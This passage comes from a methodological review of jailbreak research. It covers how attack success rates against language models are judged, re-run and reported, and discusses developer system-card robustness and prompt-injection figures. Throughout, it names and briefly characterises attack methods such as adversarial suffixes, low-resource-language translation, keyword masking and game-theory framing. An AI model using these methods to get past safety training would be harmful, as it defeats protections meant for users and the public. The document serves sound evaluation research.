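Rankings of target models seem more stable than rankings of attacks, at least when the judges are language models. PandaBench's charts rank 49 models by average ASR under each judge. The rankings by GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 correlate with one another at 0.85 to 0.95. Even the refusal-phrase rule's ranking of models has a correlation of 0.34 with GPT-4o's, compared with about 0.04 for their rankings of attacks. One reason is that average ASR varies widely across models, from below 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26% for the weakest model by GPT-4o's judgments.

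Individual models can still move many places in the rankings when the judging method changes. Four larger Qwen3 models rank between 37th and 45th safest when GPT-4o is the judge, but 3rd to 6th under the phrase rule. Qwen3 32B looks safer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the phrase rule (28% versus 33%), but less safe under GPT-4o (15% versus 2%). The same four Qwen3 models rank 21st to 30th when Qwen2.5 is the judge and 30th to 40th when Llama 3.3 is. Qwen2.5 may be more lenient toward models from its own family, but these rankings alone can't establish that.

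Nguyen and colleagues also found some stability in model rankings. Vicuna was the weakest of their three target models under the keyword rule, the classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric, even though those methods disagreed strongly about attacks. This is an easy case because Vicuna's developers gave it little safety training, and comparing two models with similar defenses would be a harder test.

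Changing the attack can reverse the order of models more easily. In Luo and Han's study, the Adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 44% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, while DSN succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 2 and 2% of those to Claude. Of the six models tested, Llama 2 was the most resistant to Adaptive and the least resistant to DSN. DSN's success on Llama 2 isn't surprising, because the researchers had generated three of the five DSN suffixes on that model.

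An attack's measured success rate also depends on how researchers run it. The random-search attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 in Chu and colleagues' study, but on only 2% in Luo and Han's. Luo and Han reused a single published template and suffix, while Chu and colleagues ran each attack separately against every target and allowed up to 50 changes to the prompt.

These two studies share four models, and averaging over all the attacks in each gives:

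| Model | Chu and colleagues | Luo and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 79% |
| Vicuna 7B | 72% | 92% |

Both studies find GPT-3.5 and Vicuna much easier to attack than the two Llama models, but they disagree about which Llama is safer. Changing the requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge can thus leave a large gap between models in place, but may reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

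## How published success rates hold up when attacks are re-run

Many papers introduce an attack and report that it succeeds on more than 90% of requests, but later tests of the same attacks often find much lower rates. Some of the original researchers used judges that count nonsense as a success, which inflates the rate. But a re-run can also score lower because the later researchers used a stricter scale, attacked a newer model or made a mistake when they rebuilt the attack, so a lower rate alone doesn't show that the original result was exaggerated.

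### What the original papers counted

Huang and colleagues surveyed 37 attack papers, chosen because they were highly cited (197 citations on average) or had appeared at leading AI and security conferences. They call keyword scoring the predominant method, but in their own table only about half of the papers used a keyword rule, and most of those combined it with another judge. Only a few, including the paper that introduced GCG, relied on keywords alone. Papers used GPT models as judges about as often as keyword rules, and roughly one in seven used human labelers. The language-model judges ranged from Vicuna 13B to GPT-4, so two papers that both used a language-model judge may have applied very different standards.

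Huang and colleagues report that the best attack scored roughly 30% on GuidedBench, and they contrast this with the rates above 90% in some earlier papers. The figures aren't on the same scale, because an ordinary attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds, while GuidedBench averages the share of checklist points that each response covers.

Suppose an attack gets answers to 90 of 100 requests, and each answer covers one of the three points on its checklist. A judge that accepts any partial answer would report a 90% success rate, while scoring by checklist would give 30%. Huang and colleagues found that many harmful responses left out key details.

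The 30% figure is AutoDAN's average success rate on only two open Llama models, so the drop from 90% to 30% doesn't measure how inflated the success rates in earlier papers were. Measuring that would require scoring the original responses again, or repeating the original experiments with the same target models and a better judge.

Older judges can also underrate an attack. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a response about debit card fraud contained some harmful information but had a sarcastic tone. StrongREJECT, PAIR's judge and the HarmBench prompt all scored it as harmless.

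### StrongREJECT's re-test of 37 attacks

In 2024, Souly and colleagues ran 37 attacks on all 313 StrongREJECT requests against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most attacks scored far below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. On GPT-4o, only two attacks averaged more than 0.5 on the rubric's 0-to-1 scale, and the higher average was 0.74. The most effective attacks were PAIR and the persuasion attack, both of which use a second language model to write prompts.

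Partial credit probably explains less of the gap here than it does in GuidedBench. Huang and colleagues found that most StrongREJECT scores were near the top or bottom of the scale.

The choice of target models matters more. GCG worked fairly well on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and Souly and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against it. If so, GCG's low score on a 2024 model is no reason to doubt a high score on a 2023 model.

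The low averages don't mean that the models were safe, either. Someone who tried all 37 attacks and kept the best response to each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. (This figure takes the highest of 37 judge scores for every request, so it also includes the judge's most generous mistakes.)

### The Scots Gaelic case

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. As an example, they printed only the opening lines of a response that seemed to begin giving instructions for a bomb.

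Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same translated request and published three complete responses. All three began much like the original response, then gave generic advice about planning the device, gathering materials, building it and testing it. None contained useful information about explosives.

The re-run is a good objection to the example, but it covers only one request, so it doesn't give a new estimate of the 43%. That figure may even have been correct under the original study's scoring, which, according to Souly and colleagues, counted any response that didn't explicitly refuse. All three new responses would count as successes under that rule, though none would pass a test of usefulness. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation attack that used four languages, including Scots Gaelic. It ranked first with a keyword rule and last with the StrongREJECT rubric.

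### Attacks that make answers worse

Published rates and re-tests may differ partly because the attacks that prevent the most refusals also tend to produce the worst answers. Souly and colleagues saw this pattern both when Dolphin, which needs no jailbreak, answered harmful requests and when GPT-4o answered harmless exam questions. A success rate based only on refusals would not reflect the loss of quality.

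Part of this correlation could, however, come from how refusals were measured, not from a real trade-off between getting past refusals and getting good answers. The measure was the share of responses from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B that contained no refusal phrase. Gibberish rarely contains a refusal phrase, so an attack that makes a model produce it scores well for preventing refusals and badly for quality. The pattern also has exceptions, since PAIR and the persuasion attack got useful answers from all three safety-trained models.

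### When the re-run is at fault

The evidence so far suggests that many published rates are too high. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), however, found that published rates mostly hold up when someone repeats the original experiment closely.

One replication study rebuilt 30 attacks using a system in which one language model turns an attack paper into a detailed plan, a second writes the code and a third checks the code against the plan. The study ran each attack under the settings of its original paper, with the same behavior set and target model and, where possible, the same judge. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published figures. The table shows some of the results.

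| Attack | Target model | Published ASR | Re-run ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% |
| SATA-MLM (masks key words in the request) | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% |
| ISA (rewords the request to change its apparent intent) | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% |

An average difference close to zero can come from large errors in both directions that cancel out. Fourteen attacks scored higher than published, 14 scored lower and two matched exactly. The typical gap was about 6 points, which is enough to reverse the order of many neighboring attacks in a ranking.

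The study is good evidence that most researchers reported success rates that their methods really produce. It can't show that the answers counted as successes were both harmful and useful, because a re-run with the original judge repeats that judge's mistakes. If a paper reported 90% because its judge counted nonsense as success, an exact reproduction would also get 90%.

Fang and colleagues also examined six attacks whose re-runs initially scored an average of 16.2 points below their published rates. A more thorough coding agent compared each re-implementation with its plan and, where available, the original code, then patched the differences. Five of the six attacks improved, and the average gap shrank to 7.6 points. About half of the apparent exaggeration in these six papers therefore came from errors in the re-implementations.

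This second pass slightly inflates the overall average. Fang and colleagues used it only for attacks that had fallen more than 10 points short, and kept the new version only if it scored at least as high as the old one. Without it, the average difference over all 30 attacks would have been between −1 and −2 points. They did not revisit the four attacks that beat their published rates by more than 10 points. They attribute the gain for one of these, SATA-MLM, partly to stronger retries, which may just have given the attack more chances.

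Having the original code makes a large difference to the success rate of a rebuilt attack. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and its code. Success rates averaged 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. The biggest difference was 48.6 points, for GTA, which presents requests as game-theory scenarios. Its paper reports 100%, so someone who rebuilt it from the text alone would have measured about half the published rate and might have concluded that the paper's result was inflated. These five attacks aren't a representative sample, since Fang and colleagues chose some of them for their unusually large gains.

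Even correct code may not reproduce a published success rate. The re-run of ISA stayed 16 points below the published figure although the code's logic matched the original. Fang and colleagues suspect that details such as message formatting and the limit on response length caused the gap.

To measure how much implementation details can matter, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The setups differed in the chat template (the standard text and markers around a user's message), the characters the attack could use, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system prompt. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, mishandling a single invisible space lowered GCG's success by 28%.

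Coding mistakes can also inflate a published success rate. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used implementations of GCG, including the one in HarmBench, often fail to remove prompts that no user could type into a chat.

A faithful copy of an attack can score much lower on a newer model. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models with one judge, GPT-4o. TAP, which had reached 86% on GPT-4o in the matched re-run, scored 0% on GPT-5.1, although other attacks reached success rates of up to 94% on that model. A lower score is therefore weak evidence about the original paper unless the re-run uses the original target model, or at least one of similar age.

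### Robustness figures from developers

Developers also publish their own safety results, mostly in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. They have an incentive to report low attack success rates, while researchers who publish jailbreaks have an incentive to report high ones. Outsiders usually can't repeat developers' tests, so they depend on what the developers disclose about the judge, requests, attacks and attempts.

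In the system card for GPT-5.6 (June 2026), OpenAI reports results on its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. The metric, not_unsafe, measures whether a response is free of content that OpenAI's policies disallow. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 says that language models grade the responses for this metric. OpenAI also warns that the error rates on these difficult cases don't represent average use.

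An error rate from this test isn't an attack success rate (ASR). If a model fails on 5% of these conversations, that doesn't mean a given jailbreak would work 5% of the time, because the error rate isn't tied to a particular attack or number of attempts.

A new OpenAI model could beat its predecessor on this test without being safer in general, because OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. If two models are equally safe overall but fail on different conversations, a test made from the first model's failures will make the second one look safer.

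The company Digital Applied (2026) summarized Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and highlighted a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, so 0.41% isn't a jailbreak rate.

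Read on its own, the figure could mean two very different things. If 0.41% of the scenarios fell within 200 attempts, the model held out in nearly all of them. But if 0.41% of the individual attempts worked, and attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.0041)^{200} \approx 56\%$$

The same calculation gives about 99% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 looks better under either reading, but an operator deciding whether to let it work on untrusted code would want to know which reading applies.

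Citing the GPT-5.6 card, the security company NeuralTrust reports that the largest model in the family scored 1.000 for resisting prompt injection through connectors (links to outside services) and 0.910 for function calling. A score of 1.000 is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. If a model passes all of $n$ independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, which is nearly 10% after 30 tests but only 0.3% after 1,000. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

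Some claims about robustness don't include a success rate. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1. That is reassuring only to the extent that skilled people searched hard for one, and it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external testing. Readers would need to know how similar the attacks and definitions of success were to compare the two companies' claims.

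Companies and their critics don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied it wasn't a real jailbreak. In August 2025, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 showed StrongREJECT results comparable to those of two earlier models, but several groups of researchers soon reported jailbreaks. These reports are consistent with the card, because a benchmark score measures how often certain known attacks work, while a single new jailbreak proves only that at least one other attack does.

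Outside tests can be more explicit about their methods. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had every apparent success judged a second time. The second judgment removes many false positives, which matters a great deal when real successes are rare among hundreds of thousands of attempts, but it can't recover successes that the first judge missed.

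### What researchers should report

Three of the teams discussed in earlier sections have published advice on reporting. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to define the estimand in advance, check that answering each request would count as a success under their definition, and report the judge's errors for each attack and target model. They also want researchers to correct the success rates if those errors differ a lot.

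Nguyen and colleagues want papers to state the judge's cutoff, whether a rate counts responses or requests, and how many responses, parallel searches and helper-model calls each attack used. They also recommend sending the unchanged request with the same settings and number of responses as the attack. Where possible, the model that guides an attack shouldn't also be the final judge, since the attack could exploit that judge's mistakes.

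Beyer and colleagues recommend using larger behavior sets and fewer improvised subsets, and recording details such as chat templates and numerical precision. They also recommend using several judges and checking a small sample by hand, such as 100 responses, for every new attack or defense. If 90 of 100 flagged responses are real successes, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to reveal that a judge accepts translated requests as answers, but too small to show which of two attacks with similar success rates works better.

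Here is an invented example of a result that follows most of this advice: "With up to 50 responses per request, the attack got a useful answer to 41 of 100 requests (95% interval 31% to 51%). Repeating the plain request 50 times got a useful answer to 28. In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the responses the judge accepted were real successes." A reader could tell that the attack beats repetition by 13 requests, and that judge errors might explain part of the lead.

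The teams differ on how to make comparisons fair. Beyer and colleagues would either fix the effort and compare success rates, or fix the success rate and compare effort, such as the number of responses each attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to show results over a range of budgets, and advise against combining compliance, severity of harm and effort into one number. Their approach gives more information but may not produce a single ranking, because one attack can take less effort while another gets more dangerous answers.

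Researchers also disagree about how much of a response to judge. HarmBench cuts every response off at the same length so that results are comparable, while Beyer and colleagues would rather judge the whole response, as a real user would see it. Judging the whole response seems better for estimating risk, provided that researchers check whether the judge handles long and short responses equally well.

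### Why current practice persists

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own recommendations, beginning with the computation required. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) for each request, plus 500 backward passes, which each take more computation. Testing it on HarmBench's 400 text requests would take more than 100 million forward passes per target model. PAIR requires less computation but can still need 60,000 passes per request. A university group that had to use a large set of requests for every experiment would test fewer ideas.

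A small set can also be enough if researchers choose it well. Beyer and colleagues cite work on general ability in which scores on 100 carefully chosen questions closely predicted scores on an exam of more than 15,000.

In Beyer and colleagues' experience, many researchers avoid shared evaluation programs because they are inflexible, unreliable or so complicated that errors are hard to spot. Academics also get little credit for maintaining this software, so a program that works today may stop working next year.

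Perhaps no definition of a successful jailbreak will cover every case, because language is ambiguous. On this view, researchers are right to be gradually improving automated judges, which are the only practical way to score so many responses.

Beyer and colleagues also point out that a field can advance with flawed measurements. Image generation improved quickly even though critics found that its standard metrics were biased and often disagreed with human judgment. But Beyer and colleagues also describe how researchers spent a decade trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial inputs, with little success, partly because faulty tests made weak defenses look strong.

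A bad metric seems to do more damage for jailbreak defenses than for image generators. People can see for themselves that a new image generator is better, but a weak defense can look exactly like a strong one until someone finds the right attack.

Limited resources are a good reason to accept small behavior sets in exploratory work, but they don't excuse most of the missing information. Beyer and colleagues note that judging responses takes few resources compared with running attacks or training a defense, so most teams could add a second judge. Reporting how many attempts each attack had requires no extra resources.
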